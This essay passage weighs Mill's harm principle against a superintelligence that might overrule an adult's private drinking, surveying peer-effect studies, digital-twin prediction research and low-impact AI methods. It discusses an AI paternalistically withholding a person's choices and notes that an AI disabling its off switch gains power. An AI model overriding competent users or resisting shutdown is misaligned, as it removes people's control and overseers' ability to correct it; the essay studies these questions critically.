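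Friends can resemble each other without influencing each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently had an injury, which also changes their weight. Friends may also live near the same fast-food restaurants. Christakis and Fowler tried to rule out such explanations by looking at who had named whom as a friend. If Pat named Lee but Lee did not name Pat, Lee's weight gain predicted Pat's, but Pat's did not predict Lee's. A new restaurant should have affected both equally.

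Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied similar methods to things that friends can hardly catch from each other. Among several thousand American adolescents, a friend's acne appeared to raise the odds of acne by 62 per cent, and a friend's headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47 per cent. Height also seemed to spread. Once the researchers allowed for shared surroundings, all three effects shrank and none was statistically significant. The acne and headache results were weak even before that adjustment, since their margins of error included no effect, but the height result casts doubt on the method.

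In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) made a more general objection. If people choose friends partly for traits that researchers have not measured, and those traits also affect behaviour, then observation cannot separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions. Looking at who named whom as a friend does not solve the problem, because they found the one-way pattern that Christakis and Fowler had taken as a sign of influence even in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody.

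Shalizi and Thomas explain why this matters with the question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian, the child being asked, might say yes because Joey inspires him, because they both like jumping off bridges, or because the bridge is collapsing. Holding Joey back helps protect Ian only if Joey's jump would influence him. Similarly, if the drinker and his neighbour both drink because they are lonely, making the drinker stop will not stop the neighbour.

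Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty when chance decides who lives with whom. In *A Natural Experiment of Peer Influences on Youth Alcohol Use*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2015) studied about 2,000 students whose university had assigned them roommates at random. Students whose roommate had drunk in high school had about one extra drinking session every two months. The effect was about twice the average for students who had themselves drunk in high school, and the researchers found no harmful influence on those who had not.

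Kremer and Levy (2008), in *Peer Effects and Alcohol Use among College Students*, found that men assigned by lottery to room with a drinker had grades a quarter of a point lower on average, and that the difference lasted into the second year. Imitation may not explain all of the difference, since a drunk roommate can also keep people awake.

For weight, the results of the better-designed studies are more mixed. In *First-year college students' weight change* (2020), van Woerden, Hruschka and colleagues followed 104 students with randomly assigned roommates and found that those with heavier roommates gained more weight. But they cite an earlier study of female students in which those with heavier roommates gained less, as Mill might have predicted. In *Association of Exposure to Communities With High Obesity With Body Type Norms* (2020), Datar, Mahler and Nicosia studied 401 teenagers from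 American military families, who largely lived where the army needed their parents. Teenagers in counties with more obesity had more than twice the odds of being obese, and were more likely to choose a heavier figure as their ideal. But in *Association of Neighborhood Geographic Spatial Factors With Rates of Childhood Obesity* (2018), Fang, Thomsen and colleagues used data on 935,800 children in Arkansas and concluded that features of neighbourhoods explained clusters of obesity better than contagion did.

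Good habits can spread too. *Causal Spousal Health Spillover Effects and Implications for Program Evaluation* (Fletcher and Marksteiner, 2017) found in clinical trial data that giving one spouse therapy for smoking or drinking greatly reduced the other's use. *Social interactions in health behaviors and conditions* (Balsa and Díaz, 2018) reviewed twenty years of economic research and found consistent evidence that people influence one another's drinking and weight, among other things.

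So Mill was too confident that a bad example does more good than harm. But the clearest evidence of influence comes from roommates and married couples, and in Guo's study the influence mostly increased drinking among students who already drank. A man who lives alone with his curtains closed can do little to tempt or warn others by his example.

### The imitator's own choice

Mill could give a better answer, which does not depend on how many people copy the drinker. Suppose a neighbour, Tom, starts drinking every night because he has seen how much the drinker enjoys it. Tom is a competent adult, he knows the risks, and the damage is to his own liver. Under the harm principle, society may not stop Tom for his own good. It would be strange if society could stop the drinker in order to protect Tom from a choice Tom has every right to make. If it could, two hermits who could see into each other's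 windows would both lose their freedom to drink, although each would keep it if he lived out of sight.

This answer fails if Tom is a child, and it does not cover harm to a third person. Suppose Tom gets drunk and hits his brother. On a traditional view, which Hart and Tony Honoré defended in *Causation in the Law* (1959), Tom's free and informed act normally makes the injury his doing and nobody else's. Feinberg, who discussed harm through copying in *Harm to Others* and called it imitative harm, thought this view too simple. In an earlier essay, *Causing Voluntary Actions*, he argued that one person can cause another to act voluntarily, and that the more predictable the reaction, the less it separates the first person from the result. On this account, a man who shouts an insult that he knows will start a fight cannot deny responsibility for the fight.

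A superintelligence might predict Tom's reaction very reliably, and it could then warn Tom or protect his brother. But the drinker has not made that prediction, and he has not dared, advised or helped Tom to do anything. Mill would also let anyone caution Tom against the drinker's example, and thought this might even be a duty. If the system instead took away the drinker's bottle, it would be treating Tom as someone who cannot respond to a warning, and if that were true, Tom would be the one who needed looking after.

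### When the drinker's liver is cured

Suppose the system repairs the drinker's liver every month. At eighty he is in excellent health after drinking every night for fifty years, so his example is no longer a warning to his neighbours. But if they can have the same treatment, copying him does much less harm, and the critics lose most of their reason for condemning the habit.

The total harm could still grow if the habit became popular enough. Suppose drinking used to kill one in 100 people who copied the drinker, and treatment cuts this to one in 10,000. If 1,000 people copied the drinker before, ten died. With treatment, more than 100,000 people would have to take up the habit for more than ten to die. That is possible if millions of people can watch the drinker's evenings, but each imitator would be accepting a hundredth of the old risk.

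Imitators are in more danger when the cure works for the drinker they copy but not for them. If it fails in one patient in ten, that patient could see a street full of healthy drinkers and wrongly conclude that drinking is safe for them too. A superintelligence that can cure livers can probably also work out who will respond to treatment. It should tell people whether the cure is likely to work for them before they start drinking, and let them decide.

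Even with a healthy liver, the drinker would still lose his evenings. He might have spent them learning the cello or becoming a better friend to his sister, and his neighbours may never notice what he has missed. Mill's argument from example is weakest here, because this loss has no painful symptoms to put people off. But because the loss is invisible, critics should also be less sure that it has happened. A quiet man with a drink may be living as well as he wants to. Even if the critics are right, Mill denies that people are accountable to others for their own self-development.

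Copying could also end something that other people value. Suppose a village choir has twenty members and needs twelve. If nine come to prefer drinking at home, the eleven who still want to sing have no choir. Curing any liver disease caused by the drinking would not bring the choir back. This is a real loss to the eleven, but they would have lost just as much if the nine had left to play chess. Unless the nine had promised to stay, the others had no right to their participation. Devlin would have worried more if the practice being lost had been part of a shared morality, but that argument does not depend on example alone. The system could help the eleven by finding singers in the next village.

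### Who spreads the example?

In 1859, the drinker's example would have reached little further than his neighbours' gossip. A system that chose what everyone watched could show his drinking to ten million strangers in one night. Online platforms already select which strangers' lives people see, although they do not control everything people watch.

If the drinker keeps his curtains closed and the system publishes its own record of his evening, the system has spread the example, not the drinker. If he films himself and invites the world to watch, he plays a larger part in spreading it. But if he stopped, a system that promotes his films because viewers like scenes of quiet drinking would probably promote somebody else's, and the same viewers would copy that person. Restraining him would then prevent nothing, just as holding Joey back does not help Ian if the bridge is collapsing.

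The system might also learn from the drinker and recommend a nightly whisky to people who have never heard of him. Those who took the advice would be following the system, not him. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill thinks that whatever people may do, others must be free to advise them to do, but he is less sure about those who make a living by promoting what society considers an evil, such as the keepers of gambling houses. He leaves open whether society may punish them while the gamblers go free. A system that promotes drinking to earn money from viewers is more like the keeper of a gambling house than a gambler.

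Changing the selection is a milder remedy than restraining the drinker, because he can still drink. The system could stop promoting material about his drinking. Or it could show the same audience what happened to people who lived as he does, including hangovers and hospital visits as often as they really occur, which would bring Mill's assumption about example closer to the truth. Newspapers have tried something similar with suicide. After Austrian journalists adopted guidelines for less sensational reporting in 1987, suicides on the Vienna underground fell sharply.

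Selection can be oppressive too. If the system hid every way of life it disapproved of, people could drink as they pleased but would rarely learn of other ways to live. Mill valued varied "experiments in living" partly because others can learn from them. Filling people's screens with frightening hospital scenes could also mislead them, much as a death from cancer led some Danish widows and widowers to neglect their heart health. A fairer system would show a representative range of lives, explain how it had chosen them, and let viewers choose differently. It would not owe the man with the camera an audience of ten million, but it should let anyone who looks for his films find them.

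The solitary drinker never wanted an audience, and if the system keeps its record of his evenings private, the only people who could copy him are his sister and a few neighbours, who have probably known about his drinking for years.

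## Mill's fallback: a bearable cost and a public that judges badly

Even if all three of Mill's replies succeed, other people may still lose something because of the man who drinks alone. His sister worries, his community gets less work out of him, and a neighbour may take up the habit. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that society should put up with such losses because the good of freedom outweighs them, because the public would interfere badly, and because nobody would be free if each person had a right to everyone else's good behaviour. He also thought that choosing how to live is part of living well, even for people who choose badly.

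### What society can afford

Mill calls merely contingent injury an inconvenience that society can bear "for the sake of the greater good of human freedom". This argument holds only while freedom is worth more than the inconvenience.

If 10,000 adults in a town of a million drink heavily at home, and each produces £500 less a year than they would sober, the town loses £5 million a year, or £5 a head. If the town's adults would each want, on average, £50 a year in return for letting the town supervise their evenings, their freedom from supervision is worth £50 million a year, ten times its cost. Teetotallers benefit too, because a town that could forbid private drinking could also forbid other things people do at home, such as reading in bed.

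A small chance of disaster could reverse the result. In this example, freedom is worth £45 per person more than it costs. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, supervision would be worth more than freedom if it removed a yearly risk of death greater than about one in 44,000 per person. This threshold is the same for a town and for the whole world, because the total value of freedom also grows with the population. Many people would tolerate less risk of a disaster that killed everybody, since there would be no later generations. But if the danger came from a few people with machines for making viruses, society could take away the machines without supervising everyone's evenings.

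Mill does not say how likely a harm must be before society may act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the required probability should fall as the harm grows. If we multiply the two, the required probability can become absurdly low. An evening of drinking with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing eight billion people would have an expected cost of £16,000, far more than a bottle of whisky is worth to the man who drinks it. But nobody could test such an estimate, and the chance of an error in the model behind it would be much greater than one in a trillion. A sober evening would also carry some tiny chance of catastrophe, possibly a larger one.

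Mill adds that society has gentler means than compulsion. It controls people's whole childhood, so he blames society if many of them grow up unable to think about distant consequences. He also warns that compulsion makes independent people rebel, as when coarse behaviour became fashionable under Charles II after years of Puritan rule. A superintelligence might strengthen the point about childhood by teaching children better than any school does. But it might also interfere too discreetly for anyone to notice and rebel, which would weaken Mill's warning.

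### An interfering public

Mill thought the strongest argument against letting the public interfere in personal conduct was that when it does, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He trusted majorities more on questions of what people owe one another, because they only have to judge how conduct would affect themselves. On private life, he thought they were as likely to be wrong as right.

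The public judges badly partly because outsiders know too little about a person's life to rely on anything but general presumptions, which may not fit the case. A magistrate may know that drink makes most people sleep badly, but not whether a particular man thinks his whisky is worth a bad night.

The public also tends to judge a person's conduct by its own tastes instead of that person's good. Mill's examples include the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power. He argued that a person's attachment to an opinion deserves more weight than someone else's offence at it, just as an owner's desire to keep a purse deserves more weight than a thief's desire to take it.

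To illustrate Mill's argument from error, suppose that stopping a man who is making a mistake does 10 units of good, and stopping one who is not does 30 units of harm. If the public is right in half the cases where it interferes, it does an average of 10 units of harm per case. Interference breaks even when the judge is right three times in four, and at 95 per cent it does 8 units of good. Mill's argument therefore counts against interference by a drinker's neighbours, who judge badly, but not against interference by a judge who is right often enough.

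### How well AI predicts individuals

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models, given information about a real person, can answer new questions as that person would. They call these models "digital twins".

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a model their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' predictions with the same people's answers in 19 new studies. They scored predictions by closeness, so a miss of one point on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. The model did almost as well when given only 14 demographic facts about each person (0.746) or no information about them (0.734), while random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting which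 people would give higher answers than others.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results from existing data. They built twins of 500 members of a German survey panel and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. The best closeness score was 0.788 and the best correlation was 0.59, though these came from different models. The panel covers subjects such as employment and household equipment, which may be easier to infer than people's tastes.

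The most detailed portraits come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). The team has since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. They repeated the surveys and games two weeks later.

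| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted exactly | Average error in the games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| The person's interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The model came fairly close to predicting people's opinions as consistently as people repeat their own answers. But the interviews and surveys did not help it predict what people did with money, partly because the simulated players were more calculating about their earnings than real people are. This difference matters for the drinker because what he tells an interviewer about whisky may not match what he does when he has a bottle.

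Averages can also hide a model's errors about unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that models' answers often stayed close to those people in general would give, and concluded that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. Such a model might be wrong about someone unusual, such as a man who is content to drink alone every night.

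In medicine, an AI only has to predict a patient's wishes better than the relatives who would otherwise decide. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The best model, which was not a language model, was right 70.6 per cent of the time and was more accurate than the participants' own partners.

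Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people from the Swiss part of the same survey. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather or very well, but their guesses were right only 35 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the question. This supports Mill's suspicion that outsiders overrate their knowledge, even when they are married to the person. But 63.3 per cent of these participants wanted resuscitation, so always guessing "yes" would have been right that often, and the model's 70.6 per cent is only a modest improvement.

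Doctors would use these tools for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends them for that purpose, while *Paediatric Preference Prediction* holds that doctors should be guided by the wishes of any adult who can still decide. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that personalised versions are useful even for incapacitated patients. If someone's messages contain evidence of what they wanted, we can read the messages, and if they don't, the model can at best rely on what similar people want. The drinker can say what he wants, so nobody needs to predict it.

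### Knowing the drinker better than he knows himself

These studies all treat the person's own answers as the correct ones. A system with a perfect score would predict that the drinker will order whisky tonight, but that prediction is no reason to stop him. To justify overruling him, it would have to predict what he would want if he knew more and reasoned better. Researchers cannot check such a prediction directly, because they cannot interview that better-informed man. The nearest test is to give the real man the information and see whether he changes his mind, and this drinker ordered the bottle after hearing the system's advice.

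A superintelligence might still be right about him. Park's participants gave a different answer to about one survey question in five after only two weeks, so what someone says tonight is an imperfect guide to what they want. If the system has noticed that the man regrets his drinking every Sunday, it can remind him on Saturday without taking the bottle away. If he agrees that he should stop but finds that he can't, he can ask the system to refuse his next order. If he understands the reminder and still thinks the evening is worth the regret, his values may differ from the system's.

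Acting on idealized values might not remove the public's tastes either, since most people's extrapolated wishes might still include others living soberly. The system could avoid this by consulting only the drinker's extrapolated wishes. Mill would then need an argument against interference by a well-informed judge who wants only what is good for the drinker.

### A right to everyone's good behaviour

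Mill replied to the temperance campaigner's claim of "social rights" by arguing that it led to an unacceptable conclusion. If I have a right to stop any misconduct that affects me, and everyone's conduct affects me, then I have a right that everybody always behave as they ought, and they have the same right over me. Mill thought this would leave no right to any freedom, except perhaps "that of holding opinions in secret". If an AI took its goals from everyone's values, even secret opinions could affect other people.

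In 1859 the campaigner could have denied that everyone's conduct affected him. He was complaining about the drinks trade, which raised his taxes, and not about what his neighbours read. If a superintelligence tied all choices together, he would lose this defence, and his principle would cover everything, just as Mill said. But he could then accept that conclusion and deny that it was absurd. Passengers in a crowded lifeboat have less freedom to stand up than people in a park, and perhaps everyone would then be in the passengers' position.

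But the lifeboat example does not support his principle. The passengers may stop someone from rocking the boat, but they have no right to demand that he be honest in his diary or hum better tunes. Their dependence on one another justifies rules against specific dangers. Greater interdependence could justify more such rules without giving anyone a right to perfect conduct from everyone else.

"Social rights" also conflict with one another because, as Mill points out, each claimant would define perfection by his own standard. If the drinker's sister thinks he ought to stay sober and an old friend thinks he ought to come out for a drink, he cannot respect both their rights. More connections between people would produce more of these conflicts. An AI could remove them by applying one standard to everyone, but if that standard always picked out a single best action, people would have no choice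 about how to act, though each would have a right to perfect conduct from everyone else.

In *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, the philosopher Jonathan Riley (2024) argues that equal rights to self-regarding liberty avoid this because everyone can exercise them at once (they are "compossible"). The drinker can have his whisky while his sister goes to bed early. In a highly connected world, this holds only if tiny effects on strangers do not violate their rights, so the argument still depends on who defines people's interests.

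### The absolutism problem

Mill says that society may never coerce a competent adult purely for his own good, but he was a utilitarian, and utilitarians normally allow exceptions to any rule when breaking it would produce more happiness. Philosophers call this conflict the absolutism problem. If stopping the drinker would take 10 units of happiness from him and give his neighbours 11, a utilitarian seems required to stop him. Ten's objection about punishing private drunkenness is an example of this problem.

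*The absolutism problem in On Liberty* (Turner 2013) argues that Mill gave adults the final say because he thought them the best judges of their own good. A better-informed AI would remove that basis. Turner later found the same concern with competence in Mill's plans for representative government, including their more elitist parts.

Riley rejects this reading because Mill knew that competent people make foolish choices and still told everyone else to leave them alone. Riley's own solution counts the liberty to choose as part of the outcome, along with whatever follows from the choice. It also relies on Mill's view that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, which Riley takes to mean infinitely more valuable. No amount of a lower pleasure can then outweigh a higher one, just as every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B in alphabetical order.

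For Riley, one of the highest pleasures is the security people feel when society enforces their rights, including the right to run their private lives. No amount of comfort for the neighbours, whether 11 units or 11 billion, could make up for losing that security. Mill can therefore forbid weighing the two inside the protected sphere and remain a utilitarian, because security would always outweigh comfort.

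Riley also argues that by "general happiness" Mill meant each person's happiness, not a total. In his *System of Logic*, Mill distinguishes a general name such as "soldier", which can apply to Jones, from a collective name such as "the 76th Regiment", which cannot. On Riley's account, general happiness rises only if somebody gains and nobody loses. In a closely connected world, that test would hardly ever favour a change. The sister is less happy if the man drinks, and he is less happy if the system stops him, so Riley needs the ranking of pleasures to decide between them.

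The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that Mill valued liberty for its own sake. He withheld it from children, which would make little sense if it were always a great good. The entry does not address Riley, who could reply that people need developed faculties to feel the higher pleasure.

The infinite gap is harder for Riley to defend. Mill explained it by suggesting that simple feelings combine into a new and higher one, as hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, but Riley admits that Mill regarded this as an unproven hypothesis. If an AI studied people's feelings and found that security was much better than comfort but not infinitely better, it could go back to weighing one against the other.

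Even an infinite weight protects only conduct inside the self-regarding sphere. Riley accepts that an owner's right to his boat gives way if someone needs it to save a drowning swimmer, because withholding it would harm another person. If the drinker's evening caused a stranger any perceptible damage without her consent, however slight, he would lose the absolute protection entirely. An AI that wanted to stop him would only have to find one such stranger, rather than show that the harm outweighed his liberty.

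### Choosing as part of a good life

Another of Mill's arguments does not require the drinker to be a good judge. Mill thought that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of living is best for him "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia connects this to Mill's view that a good life uses a person's higher capacities, including the capacity to form a plan of life, revise it and carry it out. It tests his defence of free speech by imagining philosopher-kings who censor only false beliefs. Their subjects would believe only truths, but they would lose the arguments that help people understand why those beliefs are true. A superintelligence that always chose correctly for the drinker would similarly deprive him of the chance to use his own capacity to choose.

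This argument holds however much AI comes to know, and it gives even a well-meaning judge a reason to advise the man and then leave the decision to him. It does not make every choice equally important. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that, for Mill, freedom of worship or occupation matters more than freedom to drive the wrong way down a one-way street, because it bears more on deciding what sort of person to be. By that standard, a person's control over all their evenings matters a great deal, though one bottle may matter little. Drinking can also damage the capacities that Mill wants people to use. On Turner's reading, the argument creates only a presumption against coercion.

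Other people's freedom to choose their own lives also limits the argument. If the drinker's habit forced a stranger to spend her evenings nursing him, it would take from her the same good that Mill wants to protect in him. A small inconvenience does not do this. If his habit took one second a day from each of a million people, together they would lose about 278 hours a day, but nobody would have to change their plans. But if 3,600 people had habits like his, each of the million would lose an hour a day. Society could then fairly require those 3,600 to reduce the time they take from others, while leaving each of them to decide which habits to give up.

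## Rules an AI could apply when no act is without effects

Before the system delivers the drinker's next bottle, it needs a rule precise enough for a machine to follow. Computer scientists have proposed rules that measure an act's effects and count some of them as harm. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules that reserve certain choices for each person, whatever the effects.

### Harm compared with a default

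Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned a common philosophical account of harm into a formula. On that account, an action harms a woman if she would have been better off without it. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another drug cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent of patients alive, so survival rates give no reason to prefer either. But half of the people whom the second drug kills would have lived without it. The second drug therefore harms 10 per cent of patients, and the first harms nobody. The formula is:

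Harm = Σ P(y′ | what happened) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, each y′ is an outcome that a default action might have produced instead, and U is the person's utility. The maximum leaves out cases where the default would have been worse, so a benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another. The AI then maximizes U − λ × harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and λ is 1, the first drug scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

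When Richens and colleagues applied this to a model of an antipsychotic drug, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and lost only 2 per cent of the benefit. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that an AI that scores only actions and their outcomes will do needless harm in some changed environment, because it ignores what would have happened otherwise.

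The result depends on the default action, which the formula does not specify. For a drug, the default might be a placebo. If the drinker's default is a sober evening, his whisky harms his sister by however much she worries. If it is his usual bottle, drinking it harms nobody, and staying sober benefits her. Likewise, if the AI's default is to deliver the bottle, withholding it harms him. Otherwise, withholding it only fails to benefit him.

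Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that on this approach the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that the guidelines recommend, and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula compares the prescription with itself, so the prescription counts as harmless. Beckers and colleagues therefore use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if doing it instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

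The definition of a cause that Beckers and colleagues use also covers cases in which the damage would have happened anyway. In the earlier example, hospitals collapse once more than 250,000 people are drunk, and 300,000 are. The hospitals would still collapse if any one drinker had stayed sober, so by a simple comparison of the two outcomes, no drinker harms the patients. Under the definition, any 50,000 of the drinkers together cause the collapse, and each drinker belongs to many such groups. This explains how people can do harm together, but it doesn't settle which of them should stop drinking.

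The default level still has to be set somehow. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. In America, where waiters expect tips and depend on them, he harms the waiter, but in much of Europe he does not. A default that varies from place to place has the same drawback as Rees's view of interests, because the drinker would start to harm his sister if they moved to a teetotal town. Beckers and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage because it shows people what they disagree about, but an AI has to act before they resolve the disagreement.

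People can also disagree about which alternative an act should be compared with. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car within eight seconds. Its designers assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so it steers into a fence and injures Bob, the driver. The manufacturer says that doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved. Similarly, a system that withheld the drinker's whisky could say that it had saved him from liver disease, and he could reply that it could have advised him instead.

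Richens and colleagues answered that some harmless acts count as harmful under the rival definition, and that it is too hard to compute except in simple models. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) restates the causal account for an AI that relies on its own internal model of the world, and still measures harm against a baseline decision.

A third option makes the choice of baseline more awkward. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways of dealing with dormant tuberculosis:

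| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| None | One patient in six dies, and the rest stay as they are |
| Strong antibiotics | Half recover, with side effects, and half develop tuberculosis that resists strong drugs |
| Weak antibiotics | One in six recovers without side effects, and the rest develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that switched whenever the new treatment seemed no more harmful than the old one could therefore end up with a treatment it would have rejected at the start.

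Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which cannot produce such a circle. But this measure cannot distinguish the two drugs that each leave 80 per cent of patients alive, which was the reason for defining harm by comparison. Measuring every option against one fixed baseline would also break the circle, but the ranking would then depend on the baseline chosen. For example, weak antibiotics look bad to a doctor who compares them with no treatment and acceptable to one who compares them with strong antibiotics.

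*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the comparison to a series of decisions and calculates what share of people each action leaves worse off. This share can be large even when the action helps on average. A ban on late deliveries that left 40 drinkers in 100 worse off by 1 unit would still produce an average gain of 1.4 units if it left the other 60 better off by 3. An AI that limited this share would give people with unusual tastes some protection, but it would still have to assume that allowing late deliveries was the default.

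### Limiting what the AI itself changes

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers studied the related problem of how to stop an AI from disrupting the world while it carried out a task. They soon met Stephen's objection. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote that physically "everything done or not done has an impact". They proposed giving an AI the goal U = u − μR, where u is its task, R measures its impact and μ sets the weight given to impact. Their baseline for measuring impact was a world in which nobody had ever switched the AI on.

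Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by millions or billions of broad facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, so that trivial differences would be ignored. The AI would be penalized if switching it on noticeably changed the probabilities of these facts. For example, it might serve a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and she might then swing a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein would count this as a low impact, since many small events could have swung the vote and nobody could have predicted that this one would. A superintelligence that could predict it would have to count its choice of food as a high impact.

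*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from the AI's reward for any departure from a baseline state, and shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. It tests three baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. In another, the AI earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise break at the end of the belt. The last column applies the same logic to the drinker.

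| Baseline | What the AI does in the simulation | What it might do to the drinker |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the AI started | Takes the sushi off the belt, because nobody can uneat it | Hides his whisky, because nobody can undrink it |
| The world if the AI had never acted | Rescues the vase, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break | Cures his liver, then lets it fail |
| The world if the AI had skipped only its latest action | Leaves the sushi alone and keeps the vase safe | Leaves him alone |

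The third baseline, stepwise inaction, works best because the AI is penalized only once for each change and isn't penalized for doing nothing. It can miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the AI puts it on the conveyor belt, so Krakovna and colleagues had the AI project what would happen later if it acted and if it did nothing, then compare the two.

They also needed a measure of how far apart two worlds are. Simply asking whether the AI could get back to the baseline treats one broken vase like a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, is the average over all possible states s of:

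max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach, so it costs more. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized this into attainable utility preservation. They gave the AI a set of extra goals and penalized any change in how well it could achieve them:

Penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

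Qᵢ is the value the AI could expect under goal i. The penalty covers gains in Qᵢ as well as losses, because an AI that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. In one of the tests, as few as five randomly chosen goals were enough to prevent side effects.

Both penalties measure what the AI can still do, not what the drinker can do. If the AI locked up his whisky, it would lose few options, because it could unlock the cupboard at any time, but he would be unable to drink that evening. Its designers could measure his options instead, but then they would have to decide which of his options mattered.

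Recent research mostly refines these ideas or tests them on language models. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only bad changes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes low impact one of five separate objectives and ranks it above the AI's task, so the AI cannot sacrifice low impact to perform the task better.

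In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Telling agents which of their changes had broken something seemed to help them find safer ways of granting favours. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on language-model agents tests for side effects after training instead of teaching agents to avoid them. *HarvestBench* (2026), one such test, measures how much fuel an agent will give up to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention.

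*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to Mill. It counts an action as having side effects only if the action changes something on a list written into a contract, such as a financial ledger or a message to a third party, and the AI cannot quickly and cheaply reverse the change. Like Miller's short list of interests, this list works because people settle it beforehand.

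Even this definition compares each action with doing nothing, which is hard to define for a system that runs the distillery and the van. Every delivery is a side effect if doing nothing means leaving the van in the garage, but if it means carrying on as usual, refusing to deliver is the side effect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a different baseline, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, in which the AI always hands the decision to a human. This would suit the drinker very well, but to use it, the system must already have identified the decision as his and not his sister's.

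### Matching shirts

One way to settle who decides is to give each person rights over outcomes. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) explains the economist Amartya Sen's version, which applies to pairs of outcomes that differ only in a matter private to one person. If that person prefers one of the two, society must not choose the other while the preferred one is available.

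In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that such rights can conflict. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) sets out the example with two people, here called Ann and Bob, who must each wear a white or a blue shirt. Each has a right over the colour of their own shirt, but Ann wants to match Bob and Bob wants to differ from Ann.

| Ann wears | Bob wears | Why a right rules this out |
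|---|---|---|
| White | White | Bob would rather be in blue |
| White | Blue | Ann would rather be in blue |
| Blue | Blue | Bob would rather be in white |
| Blue | White | Ann would rather be in white |

Every outcome violates somebody's right, even though each person claimed control only over their own shirt. An AI that tried to give everyone the results they wanted within their own sphere could not succeed here. The conflict arises because people care about one another's choices, so it would probably be more common in a world where everyone could see what everyone else was doing.

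Game forms avoid the conflict by defining rights as permitted moves. A game form lists the people, the moves open to each, and the outcome of every combination of moves. Ann may put on either shirt, and so may Bob. If they end up in different colours, Ann is disappointed, but nobody has violated her right, because she never had a right to match. Their preferences play no part in defining the rights. Similarly, the drinker may order whisky and drink it at home. His sister may plead with him or stay away, but she has no right to his sobriety, because that is not a move she can make.

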